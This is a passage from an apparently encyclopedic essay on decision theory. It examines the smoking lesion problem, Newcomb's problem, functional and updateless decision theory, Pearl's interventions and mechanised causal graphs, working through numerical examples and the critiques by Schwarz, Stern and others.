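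Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused". They agree with Eells that it is unrealistic for people to be so ignorant of their own desires. They also think the consistency problem makes the smoking lesion unfair to EDT, and they advise philosophers to abandon it. *Coherent Care* also uses the smoking lesion to argue that some decision problems are "wrong" in a way that is hard to explain if a problem is just a single point of decision.

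As a replacement, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a case in which a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth will send her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter arrives and explains this. Under EDT she pays, since paying would mean that she has no termites. Knowing her own mind perfectly wouldn't change that, so the tickle defence doesn't help. Under CDT and FDT she refuses, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites.

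This is a better test than the lesion, but it doesn't clearly show that conditional probabilities are the problem. Suppose the homeowner's prior probability of termites is 0.1. By the updateless formula, a policy of paying loses $100,900 on average and a policy of refusing loses $100,000, so she refuses, even though this formula uses conditional probabilities just as EDT's does. Her mistake under EDT may be to update on the letter before choosing. *Did EDT get it right all along?* (Treutlein 2017) explains similar blackmail cases this way.

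### Why FDT smokes but takes one box

FDT treats a predictor differently from a lesion because of what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. If the sum were different, both displays would be different, although neither calculator affects the other. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a mere correlation, and supposing that one were green gives no reason to suppose that the other would be green too.

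In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of Fiona's procedure, so when she imagines the procedure outputting "both boxes", she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000, taking one box has an expected payoff of $990,000 and taking both has an expected payoff of $11,000. In the smoking lesion problem, when she imagines the procedure outputting "smoke", only her act changes. Her diagram for Newcomb's problem has arrows from the procedure to both the act and the forecast, while her diagram for the lesion problem has no arrow from the procedure to cancer. A follower of EDT or CDT can use the same model for both problems and change only the labels.

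In 2010, Yudkowsky used CDT's own standards to argue for separating the two problems. If a causal decision theorist could bind herself to take one box before the predictor made its forecast, she would do so, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. But she would refuse to bind herself to abstain from smoking, even before any cancer spread, because this would deprive her of cigarettes and do nothing for her health.

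This shows that the problems differ in a way that should interest a causal decision theorist, but not that she should take one box if nobody offered her the commitment in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent should act as she would have committed herself to act, but some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that what is rational can change once the forecast has been made.

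### A predictor that implants the lesion

The two problems can be combined. Suppose a predictor studies each person's decision procedure in childhood, forecasts whether she will smoke, and is right 90 per cent of the time whichever she does. If it foresees smoking, it implants the lesion. The lesion then causes cancer at the usual rates but has no influence on what she chooses. For an updateless agent, the probability of the lesion now depends on her policy:

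- W(smoke) = 0.9 × (−80) + 0.1 × 5 = −71.5
- W(abstain) = 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × (−5) = −13.5

UDT therefore recommends abstaining, as do FDT and EDT. With these payoffs, all three recommend it whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 56 per cent. CDT still recommends smoking, since smoking can't change whether Susan has the lesion. If she expects to smoke, she puts her chance of having it at 0.9 and calculates an expected payoff of −71.5 for smoking and −81.5 for abstaining.

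Susan's physical situation when she chooses could be the same as in the original problem, even though people come to have the lesion in a different way. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that such history generally matters to what one should do. In his example, a blackmailer will ruin someone unless she pays $1. FDT can require her to refuse because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He could say the same about Susan, who can't choose not to have had a lesion implanted.

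Defenders of FDT reply that its followers do better. This predictor would give the lesion to 900 of a thousand people who follow CDT, for an average utility of −71.5, but to only 100 of a thousand who follow FDT, for an average of −13.5. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would rather compare how agents do once they face a given decision, however it arose. By that standard CDT does better, because a smoker always ends up 10 units of utility better off than an abstainer with the same lesion status and the same luck with cancer.

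One reader objected that the situations in which CDT does better are impossible. If the predictor never makes mistakes, nobody abstains with the lesion or smokes without it, so there is nothing to compare. Schwarz answered that he meant reliable but fallible predictors. With 90 per cent accuracy, all four combinations occur.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Schwarz replies that this restriction settles little until they specify the kind of dependence. An evidential decision theorist could read it as evidential dependence and again point out that abstainers have higher average utility in the original smoking lesion. A causal decision theorist could say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

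Another of Schwarz's cases involves no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So FDT recommends having children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a follower of CDT would. The same reader replied that if everyone in the family followed FDT, the man's father and every earlier ancestor would have needed the same reason, which leads to an impossible regress. That reply works only if sons and fathers always choose alike. In the version where they only tend to, Schwarz sees no sense in which FDT agents do better.

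Much of this dispute depends on what a decision theory is for. Someone designing an agent that will later meet the lesion-implanting predictor should make it an abstainer, and Schwarz can agree. He suggests that one way to measure success is to ask what an engineer should build. But he thinks that Susan, who has already met the predictor, faces a different question. A defender of FDT thinks it is the same question, because the predictor examined the reasoning that Susan is now going through.

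### The alien implant

In both versions of the lesion problem, Susan knows how the lesion is connected to her choice. In a story from an online forum, people lack this knowledge. Autopsies reveal that people have a black box in their brains, apparently put there by aliens, with a dial that has two positions. Everyone with the dial in the first position smoked and got cancer, which the box causes by a simple physical mechanism, while everyone with it in the second position neither smoked nor got cancer. Nobody can tell whether the box predicts people's choices and sets the dial to match, or whether the dial causes those choices.

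An updateless agent could try to average over the two explanations. Let *r* be her credence that the box forecasts choices. Suppose that if it doesn't, one dial in five is in the first position whatever she decides. With the usual payoffs, and with cancer certain in the first position, the scores are:

- W(smoke) = *r* × (−90) + (1 − *r*) × (−10) = −10 − 80*r*
- W(abstain) = *r* × 0 + (1 − *r*) × (−20) = −20 + 20*r*

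She should abstain if *r* is above 0.1. A fairly small chance of prediction is enough because avoiding cancer is worth much more than a cigarette. EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking, whatever *r* is.

The story's author rejects such calculations. He thinks that anyone who cares only about the outcome won't smoke, and he calls the expected utilities fake because they don't match what anyone would expect to happen. He has a point, because if the dial controls people's choices, the calculation gives smoking a score of −10, although every smoker on record got cancer and scored −90. The −10 comes from supposing that Susan might smoke with the dial in the second position, which nobody has ever done.

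A critic asked what would happen if someone persuaded other people to stop smoking. If the box forecasts choices, it would have predicted their change of mind, so persuading them would save their lives. If the dial controls choices, persuasion would not change who has it in the first position. Either those people could not be persuaded, or they would abstain and get cancer anyway, which would end the perfect correlation. The author replied that anyone he persuaded would already have had the dial in the second position. This preserves the correlation, but it means he would be persuading only people who were never going to get cancer.

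### Must both problems have the same answer?

The implant story is part of a more general argument based on the structure that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion share. If that structure is all that matters, a consistent theory must recommend taking the small gain (the £1,000 or the cigarette) in both problems or in neither. CDT recommends taking both boxes and smoking, while EDT in its plainest form recommends taking one box and abstaining. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Gibbard and Harper the similar view that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke.

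The forum writer who defends this argument says that when a detail changes the answer to one problem, a matching detail changes the answer to the other. If the lesion works through a desire that Susan can observe, she can smoke even under EDT. Similarly, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a rich man who relies on what people have written about the problem online. A player who finds this out can reread her old comments and take both boxes under EDT. In a real example of either problem, the choice itself must change what the agent believes about the earlier state, and she must have no prior information that explains away the correlation. When both problems meet these requirements, he sees no relevant difference between them.

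Defenders of FDT distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion by imagining that a procedure's output changes everywhere the procedure is run. If the output changes from "both boxes" to "one box" in both the player and the predictor's model of her, she gets the million. If it changes from "smoke" to "abstain" in everyone who runs Susan's procedure, with or without the lesion, the same people still get cancer. The forum writer answers that the forecast is based on the physical state of the player's brain. If imagining a different choice can mean imagining a different brain, and therefore a different forecast, why can't it mean imagining a brain without the lesion?

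The answer depends on what the lesion does. If it only gives people a craving, someone with the lesion and someone without it can run the same procedure, so Susan can suppose that her procedure has a different output without supposing that she lacks the lesion. Then a theory can consistently recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this one, because it relies on a real difference between the problems that their payoffs don't show. But if the lesion helps determine which procedure she has, a different output may well be a sign of a different brain, as the forum writer says.

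### When the lesion influences the procedure

Neal's lesion that acts on the decision rule is of this second kind. Caspar Oesterheld's *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* turns the idea into a version of Newcomb's problem. A study has found that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene and that people who take one box don't. The predictor looks only at the player's DNA and puts the million in the opaque box if she lacks the gene.

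According to Treutlein, Dai argued that an updateless agent's choice could still matter here. Suppose the study finds which genes correlate with which decision algorithms. If updateless agents take one box, whichever genes they have will correlate with taking one box, so reading their DNA indirectly predicts their choice.

Treutlein designed a case to exclude this possibility. On the day the predictor created the player, it flipped a coin. If the coin landed heads, the predictor made her so that she would take one box in this very problem, and it put the million in the box. If the coin landed tails, it made her so that she would take both, and it left the box empty. She doesn't know how it ensured her choice. It may have given her a particular decision theory or added a single fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

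Treutlein thinks she should take one box, as EDT recommends, because doing so means the coin landed heads. Many people respond that she has no choice to make. He answers that physics determines everyone's choices, including those of players in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but people still have to deliberate.

One commenter objected that the case separates what people do from what they decide. If someone taught EDT to a group of the predictor's children, they would all decide to take one box, but those whose coin landed tails would find themselves taking both. The winners would get their million because of the coin, not because of EDT. Treutlein replied that the predictor could have made the tails children impossible to convince of EDT, in which case they would take both boxes deliberately.

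Even people familiar with UDT disagree about what it recommends here. Treutlein, who says he is unsure, expects an updateless agent to take both boxes. He quotes an account in which the agent ignores what the lesion has already written into its code and decides as if starting afresh. A commenter who had worked on UDT for years expected a selfish updateless agent to take one box, because one can prove from the description of the case that taking one box goes with finding the million. Another commenter thought that the agent's choice determines which of the two possible worlds it is in, since the predictor would never have put a one-boxing agent in the tails world. A defender of FDT said that an FDT agent takes both boxes and makes no mistake, because anyone whose coin landed tails was going to take both boxes whatever theory she followed.

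Treutlein noticed that the argument about which world the agent lives in would also apply to the smoking lesion. An updateless agent who abstains would make it more likely that she lives in a world where she doesn't have the lesion. UDT would then recommend the same acts as a version of EDT that chooses policies from the prior.

Susan's numbers help explain the disagreement. Suppose people's procedures output "smoke" at the rates in the original table. If the lesion gives people procedures *because of* what those procedures output, as the coin-flipping predictor does, the output of Susan's procedure is as strong a sign of the lesion as smoking was in that table. The updateless scores then equal EDT's, −37.5 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so she should abstain.

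But the lesion might affect which procedure people have for a reason unrelated to what the procedure outputs, perhaps because it makes them enjoy long chains of reasoning. Suppose this makes Susan's procedure twice as common among people with the lesion. Having the procedure then raises her probability of having the lesion from 0.2 to 0.333, whatever the procedure outputs. Smoking scores −23.3 and abstaining −33.3, so she should smoke. This is the more natural story for a lesion, since selecting procedures by their output requires something very like a predictor.

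The lesion might also change one step in people's reasoning, so that the altered procedure outputs "smoke" and the unaltered one doesn't. Susan then doesn't know which procedure she has. Learning that hers outputs "smoke" would be evidence that it is the altered one, so the updateless formula, read literally, favours abstaining. But Dai's agent knows its own source code, and the commenter who had worked on UDT listed uncertainty about one's code among the theory's unsolved problems. Under FDT, Susan could use Fiona's diagram, hold the lesion fixed while she imagines a different output, and smoke.

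That verdict depends on the diagram being right, and Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to work out what else would be different if a procedure gave an output that it mathematically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general method for constructing these diagrams, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The lack of a method matters little when the lesion only causes a craving, or when the predictor has a model of Susan, because it is fairly clear what should change along with her output. But when the lesion helps determine which procedure she has, the dispute is about whether to hold the lesion fixed, and any diagram assumes an answer.

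## Deciding where a choice may be treated as an intervention

CDT and FDT both hold Susan's lesion fixed by cutting an arrow on a causal diagram. Susan knows the arrow is there, because she knows the lesion makes people smoke. She needs a reason to calculate as if it were absent, and to cut at one place rather than another.

### What the cut does to the numbers

Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets the variable X to x. In *Causation and Decision Theory*, Pearl (2021) says a rational agent should weight each outcome by the probability that it would follow if she performed do(X = x), rather than by its probability conditional on X = x.

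In Susan's causal model, the probability of any combination of lesion, smoking and cancer is a product of three factors:

P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

If she learns that someone smokes, she keeps all three factors and discards the people who abstain, which raises the probability of the lesion to 0.5. The operation do(smoke) instead deletes the middle factor and sets smoking directly. Smoking is then no longer connected with the lesion, so the lesion's probability stays at 0.2, which gives CDT's scores of −12 and −22.

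But the middle factor accurately describes Susan. If she has the lesion, it will probably cause her to smoke, and if we delete the factor, we seem to be pretending that it won't.

It is less of a pretence than it looks. Sjölander's structural equations obey a rule that statisticians call *consistency*: an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves everything else as it was. If Susan is going to smoke, do(smoke) describes what will actually happen to her, lesion and all. Only do(abstain) describes something that won't happen. The original thousand people can be divided by what they would do without any intervention:

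| Average utility | If made to smoke | If made to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| The 320 who would smoke anyway | −37.5 | −47.5 |
| The 680 who would abstain anyway | 0 | −10 |
| Everyone | −12 | −22 |

The bottom row is the weighted average of the two rows above it. Those rows differ because the lesion influences who smokes, so the calculation is consistent with that influence. CDT compares two numbers in the same row, and smoking is better by 10 in every row. EDT compares the −37.5 for people who smoke with the −10 for a different group, the people who abstain.

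This supports a common reply, that an intervention is only a question we answer using a model. Someone who asks what would happen to the 680 abstainers if they smoked isn't claiming that nothing caused them to abstain. But the reply doesn't explain why Susan should ask that question rather than EDT's equally clear question of how smokers and abstainers actually fare.

### Compelled acts and free acts

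Pearl's justification is that an act can play two roles. In his lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, he draws the same act on two diagrams. The first shows a *compelled act*, a reaction to be explained, with arrows running into it from its causes, and the second shows a *free act*, a decision, with those arrows removed. A researcher who wants to know why Susan smokes needs the first diagram, while Susan needs the second when she decides whether to smoke. Pearl sums up the rule in a short rhyme, which says that nobody should decide whether to perform an act based on what it may reveal about the motives behind such acts.

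He calls free will an illusion and asks what mental activity produces it, whether the distortion is harmless, and what computational use it might have.

Pearl supports the rule with examples of absurd choices people could make if they relied on conditional probabilities. They would avoid going to the doctor to make it less likely that they were seriously ill. They would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. A doctor would give a drug to a patient of undisclosed sex but refuse it to a patient known to be a man or known to be a woman, or do the reverse.

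In the drug example, 60 per cent of patients of one sex recovered with the drug and 70 per cent without it. For the other sex, the rates were 20 and 30 per cent. So the drug looks harmful for both. But in the combined figures it looks helpful, with a recovery rate of 50 per cent against 40, because 30 of the 40 patients who took it belonged to the sex that recovers more often, compared with only 10 of the 40 who didn't. Since half the patients were of each sex and prescribing the drug doesn't change anyone's sex, do(drug) gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, while do(no drug) gives 0.5, so the doctor should withhold the drug.

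An evidential decision theorist can agree with Pearl about all of these cases. If the doctor doesn't know the patient's sex, his prescribing the drug is not evidence about it. Someone who moves a barometer's needle knows why it moved, and a patient already knows the symptoms that make her want to see a doctor. In each case the agent's other evidence removes the correlation, much as in the tickle defence. Susan's case is harder because the lesion is hidden and she may have no such evidence.

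Pearl thinks research on causal models has settled the debate. That research does provide a good way to calculate what an act would cause. But evidential decision theorists doubt that Susan should be calculating this, and a better method doesn't answer their doubt.

### Is the disagreement only about what an act is?

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that the two sides might not disagree about rational choice at all. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, reconstructs their argument. Everyone can use EDT's formula, and the disagreement is about which event counts as the act. If Susan's option is "I smoke", she conditions on smoking. If it is "I intervene so that I smoke", she conditions on the intervention:

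V(decide to smoke) = Σ P(K | decide to smoke) × u(K and smoke)

On the diagram, the intervention is an extra variable with an arrow going into smoking and none coming in. It shares no cause with the lesion, so the two are probabilistically independent by the *causal Markov condition*, a standard axiom of causal modelling. P(lesion | decide to smoke) is therefore 0.2, and EDT's own formula gives −12 and −22. Schwarz notes in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that Pearl and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock have endorsed the suggestion. Hitchcock's 2016 paper also extended the analysis to further decision problems.

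This would turn a dispute about rationality into a factual question about whether Susan's act is an intervention. She has some evidence that it isn't, since the lesion influences other people's smoking and she has no reason to think she is special. Suppose that she has credence *w* that she is intervening, that she follows the pattern in the table if she isn't, and that people who intervene smoke as often as everyone else. Under EDT, the expected utility of abstaining then exceeds that of smoking by 37.5 × (1 − *w*) − 10. EDT therefore recommends smoking only if *w* is above about 0.73, which is a high credence for someone in her position.

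Stern describes a reply that doesn't require this confidence. A choice is *genuine* only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the problem, and the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. Even if Susan thinks she probably isn't making a genuine choice, she should set that possibility aside and choose for the case in which she is.

That restriction is strange because, if Susan is 95 per cent sure that the lesion or its absence controls her choice, the theory's advice covers only the 5 per cent chance that it doesn't, although she has to live with the result either way. The restriction also comes close to assuming free will in the strong sense that the story rules out.

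### Interventions that nobody performs

Schwarz argues that the required interventions may not exist. In a causal model, an intervention on a choice works through the choice's error term, which stands for influences that the model leaves out. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes mistakes only because it can't see the player's disposition perfectly, and that this disposition fully determines what she does. Her choice then has no error term for an intervention to work through, but she still has to decide. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have a freedom that escapes causation, so a decision theory shouldn't presuppose such freedom.

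Adding an error term doesn't necessarily help. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the player's muscles sometimes make her take one box, whatever her disposition. The fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense because they are independent of her disposition. But she can't control them, so it makes no sense for her to choose by asking what else would be true if one occurred. Susan would make the same mistake if she evaluated smoking by supposing that a muscle spasm had put the cigarette in her mouth.

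### Uncertainty about the chances

Even an independent intervention can be evidence about cancer if Susan is unsure of the chances. Stern explains why with an example of two weather forecasters. The first says that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai each have a chance of 0.8, and the second says that each has a chance of 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts the forecasters equally starts with a credence of 0.6 in bad air. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, she should trust the first forecaster more, so her credence in bad air in Shanghai rises to about 0.67, even though she hasn't discovered any causal connection between the cities.

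Schwarz gives figures for a case like Susan's, in which the agent thinks two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the chance that she will intervene to smoke and the chance of cancer are both 0.9. Under the second, both are 0.1. Intervening to smoke would raise her credence in the first hypothesis to 0.9, and her credence in cancer to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Intervening to abstain would lower her credence in cancer to 0.18. With Susan's usual payoffs, smoking has an expected utility of −72 and abstaining −18. Meek and Glymour's method therefore recommends abstaining, even though the agent is certain that the intervention and cancer are causally unconnected.

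Foreknowledge creates a different problem. In another of Stern's cases, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better when the cause is their mother's smoking than when it is a genetic condition. If she intervenes to smoke, the smoking may explain the low weight, which makes the genetic condition less likely. EDT's formula then gives her a reason to take up smoking, though smoking can't change the baby's genes. The Markov condition allows her intervention to be correlated with the genetic condition because she already knows about a common effect of smoking and that condition.

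Stern has two ways of dealing with uncertainty about the chances. In a 2017 theory, which Schwarz spells out, the agent calculates the value of an intervention separately under each causal hypothesis and averages the results by her *present* credences:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × Σ Cr(O | do(A) and K) × V(O)

Here Cr is credence, K is a causal hypothesis, O is an outcome and V is its value. In Schwarz's case, the probability of cancer is now 0.5 for both acts, so smoking scores −40 and abstaining −50.

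In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern keeps EDT's formula and restricts what counts as a choice. He suggests that each option must have the same chance immediately before a genuine choice. Intervening to smoke then has a chance of 0.5 under both hypotheses, so it favours neither, and the scores are again −40 and −50. He finds this view attractive because it solves all of Meek and Glymour's problems at once, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. He also acknowledges that genes, upbringing and personality dispose people to choose in particular ways. In Susan's story, people with the lesion smoke four times as often as people without it. If these frequencies reflect the chances just before people choose, nobody in the story makes a genuine choice.

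Schwarz instead concludes from the 2017 theory that interventions aren't needed. Without them, the theory is more or less Lewis's formula, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Once Susan supposes that she has the lesion, or that she doesn't, smoking carries no further information about cancer, so she can condition on smoking without cutting any arrows.

So CDT can recommend smoking without treating Susan's choice as uncaused. But she still has to justify giving the lesion a probability of 0.2 for both acts, and cutting the arrow was supposed to provide that justification.

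### Why ask about an intervention?

The question matters partly because an agent who never breaks a correlation can get stuck with a bad habit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she nearly always takes $1, she takes $100 only when a ray has struck. Under EDT, taking the $100 therefore has an expected value of −$900, so she takes the $1 again. Under CDT, the chance of a ray is the same whichever she takes, so she takes the $100.

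An evidential decision theorist can answer that someone who expected to take $100 would keep taking it because, for her, taking $1 would be evidence of a ray. That is true, but it makes EDT's advice depend on which habit she starts with.

Another reason is that an intervention corresponds to an experiment. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how researchers could measure the probabilities that CDT needs by finding agents similar to the one deciding, assigning each an act at random and recording the results. In Susan's case, 22 per cent of those assigned to smoke would get cancer, and so would 22 per cent of those assigned not to. This result seems relevant to her even though nobody is assigning her act, because a cigarette has the same effect on her as on the people in the trial.

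The experiment is less convincing in Newcomb's problem. The players' choices have to be assigned from outside, so that the predictor can't foresee them. The experiment then shows how players do when the predictor doesn't know what they will choose, but a real player knows that the predictor probably does know.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about CDT. Suppose a CDT agent takes both boxes from a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had he taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing, which could happen only if the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

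Treating a choice as an intervention can lead an agent to reject a good deal. Suppose Death predicts perfectly which city the agent will go to, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to him. For $1 he can buy a truly random coin that even Death can't predict, which would give him an even chance of surviving. He refuses because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice when he evaluates each city, so the better city already seems to offer at least an even chance. The intervention removes the connection between his choice and Death's location, which he ought to be using.

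### Four places to make the cut

Several steps lie between Susan's lesion and her cigarette. She has a decision rule, such as EDT or CDT. Her procedure applies the rule and produces an output, she makes a choice, and her hand moves. Suppose each step determines the next. Whichever step she intervenes on, the lesion comes before it, so the lesion's probability stays at 0.2 and the scores are −12 and −22. Sjölander's policy-maker, for example, intervenes on the decision rule. The smoking lesion problem therefore can't show which step should be treated as the intervention.

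A device like the lesion-implanting predictor, with the same 90 per cent accuracy, can separate the four places if it examines only one of the steps. What Susan should do depends on where she makes the cut:

| Where she cuts | Device reads her choice | Device models her procedure | Device detects her decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily act | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Choice | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
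| Output of the procedure | Abstain | Abstain | Smoke |
| Decision rule | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

If she cuts at the step the device examines, or at an earlier one, changing that step also changes her chance of having the lesion. Smoking then scores −71.5 and abstaining −13.5. If she cuts at a later step, the lesion stays fixed and smoking is better by 10.

The first column involves only ordinary causation. If the device scans Susan's brain after she has chosen but before her hand moves, her choice can cause the lesion. A causal decision theorist who counts choices as options will tell her to abstain, while one who counts only bodily movements will tell her to smoke. Counting choices seems better, because Susan can control her hand only by choosing. It is less clear that she controls her decision rule. A teacher might change it, but Susan is already using it to decide about the cigarette.

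### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues make these differences precise. In a *mechanised causal graph*, each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which fixes how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's policy. (They call it a "decision rule", but it assigns acts to observations and is not a theory like EDT.) Each decision theory then has its own formula for expected utility:

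- EDT uses E[U | act, observations].
- CDT uses E[U | do(act), observations].
- FDT uses E[U | do(policy)].

In Newcomb's problem, the player's policy influences both her act and the prediction. If she sets the act, she cuts it off from the policy, so it no longer carries information about the prediction. If she sets the policy, both the act and the prediction can change.

MacDermott and colleagues also define two less familiar theories. Updateless EDT conditions on the policy, and updateless CDT intervenes on it. Their method extends easily to Susan. Suppose the lesion influences her policy, or that a predictor implants it after examining her policy. With the score for smoking first, the results are:

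| | Lesion influences the policy | Predictor implants the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | −37.5, −10 | −71.5, −13.5 |
| Updateless EDT | −37.5, −10 | −71.5, −13.5 |
| CDT | −12, −22 | smoking better by 10 |
| Updateless CDT | −12, −22 | −71.5, −13.5 |
| FDT | −12, −22 | −71.5, −13.5 |

Theories that condition on the act and theories that treat it as an intervention give different answers in the ordinary smoking lesion problem. When a predictor is involved, CDT, which treats the act as the intervention, also gives a different answer from theories that treat the policy as the intervention.

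MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. It also needs only observed frequencies.

Updateless CDT and FDT have the same scores in the table, but they disagree when two agents run the same code. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, a physical intervention on one agent's policy leaves the copy's policy unchanged, so updateless CDT recommends defecting. FDT uses a logical intervention, which changes what the code does wherever it runs, so it recommends cooperating. Researchers could learn the effects of physical interventions by assigning acts or policies at random, but MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to learn the effects of logical interventions.

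Their graphs also help with predictions that the agent can see. Suppose the device shows Susan an accurate scan before she decides. If she smokes exactly when the scan is clear, and the device gives the lesion only to people it predicts will smoke, its prediction about her will always be wrong. To avoid this, the device can predict what she would do *on seeing a clear scan*. It gives the lesion to 90 per cent of people who would smoke in that case and to 10 per cent of those who would abstain.

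Now suppose her scan is clear. EDT and CDT both recommend smoking, since she knows that she doesn't have the lesion. FDT and updateless CDT recommend abstaining. A policy of abstaining after a clear scan and smoking after a bad one scores −12.5, whereas always smoking scores −71.5. Here the theories disagree about whether to use the observation, as well as about where to intervene.

### Learning and doing

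Two people in an online discussion of free will disagreed about whether Susan can cut the arrow from the lesion to her choice. The one who would abstain accused the one who would smoke of secretly assuming that his own choice was uncorrelated with the lesion, although he accepted the correlation for everyone else. The smoker replied that abstaining would change an estimate but not the world.

The abstainer compared the smoker's view to two rows of coins, arranged so that each coin shows the same face as its partner in the other row. Turning over one coin doesn't change its partner, so the correlation disappears. He thought this was the wrong picture of Susan's choice, because the lesion is correlated with the choice itself, not with some earlier state that the choice then disturbs.

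He is right about the statistics, and the do-operator treats the choice like turning over a coin. But the smoker doesn't have to assume the choice is uncorrelated with the lesion. The comparison between people who would smoke anyway and people who would abstain anyway includes the correlation, and smoking is better by 10 in both groups.

The smoker then separated deciding to smoke from smoking. When Susan decides to smoke, she learns something about the lesion and should revise her estimate, but the smoking itself has no effect on cancer. To separate the two, he imagined someone who decides to smoke on an island without tobacco, where she learns the same bad news about the lesion but cannot smoke.

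The abstainer divided it into three parts instead. At one o'clock Susan wants to smoke, at two she decides to, and at three she smokes. The lesion is correlated with her decision at two. She can't find out what she has decided without deciding it, so she can't learn her decision first and choose afterwards.

The smoker's division shows that smoking at three is harmless. If Susan has decided to smoke, going ahead scores −37.5 and stopping scores −47.5. If she has decided to abstain, smoking after all scores 0 and abstaining scores −10. Both comparisons assume that changing her mind would give her no further evidence about the lesion. The abstainer can deny this, since changing her mind would be another decision. He can also accept everything the smoker says about three o'clock and still think that at two she should decide not to smoke. To answer him, the smoker has to justify treating the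 decision itself as an intervention, and the division into learning and doing doesn't justify that.

### How people treat their own choices

Psychologists have studied whether people treat their own choices as interventions. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) suggest that people deliberate with simplified causal models and imaginary interventions. An event that someone brings about by intervention is not evidence of its usual causes, so a person who thinks of her choice as an intervention would ignore what it might reveal about her.

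*Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that support this theory. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario, as one would expect if they were asking what their choices would bring about.

In a further test, Saito and Shimazaki's *Causal reasoning in decision making* varied the base rate and asked participants to judge probabilities given a deliberately chosen action, an intervention, or an observation. This tests the theory more directly than asking people what they would choose. If people think of their choices as interventions, they should make the same judgements about chosen actions as about interventions, and different ones about observations.

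A 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky suggests the opposite. Subjects changed how long they endured cold water when told that endurance indicated health. Since this couldn't make them healthier, they seem to have been producing good news about themselves, as a follower of EDT might.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. Hagmayer and Sloman's theory is about deliberate choices, and how long someone endures pain may depend partly on effort and attention that she doesn't consciously control. She might also find the good news less convincing if she noticed that she was holding out to get it.

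This affects how much weight intuitions about Susan's case deserve, but it does not settle what she should do, because people can reason badly. Egan found it clear that she should smoke. If people habitually think of choices as interventions, many would agree with him whether or not the habit is justified. The same habit should make people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, yet opinion there is divided. Anyone who uses the habit to explain the intuition about Susan therefore has to explain why a predictor weakens the habit.

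## Deciding whether an agent may predict its own choice

Under EDT, Susan treats her own act as evidence before she has decided what to do. The usual definition of conditional probability then requires her to assign a probability to smoking, but several philosophers deny that she can do this while she is still deciding.

### The thesis that deliberation excludes prediction

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two theses about an agent who is choosing. The weak thesis is that she never gives an option a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives her options no probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis, the one that threatens EDT.

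The thesis applies only to an agent's predictions about the choice she is currently deliberating over. A friend may think Susan 32 per cent likely to smoke, and Levi allows Susan to estimate how she will choose next week. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) distinguishes the thesis from the claim that free choices are unpredictable. On that claim, nobody could always predict a free agent's act, even with full information about her and even if her way of deciding involves no chance.

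Losing one credence means losing others. If smoking is a sign of the lesion, the probability calculus gives

P(smoke) = [P(lesion) − P(lesion | abstain)] / [P(lesion | smoke) − P(lesion | abstain)]

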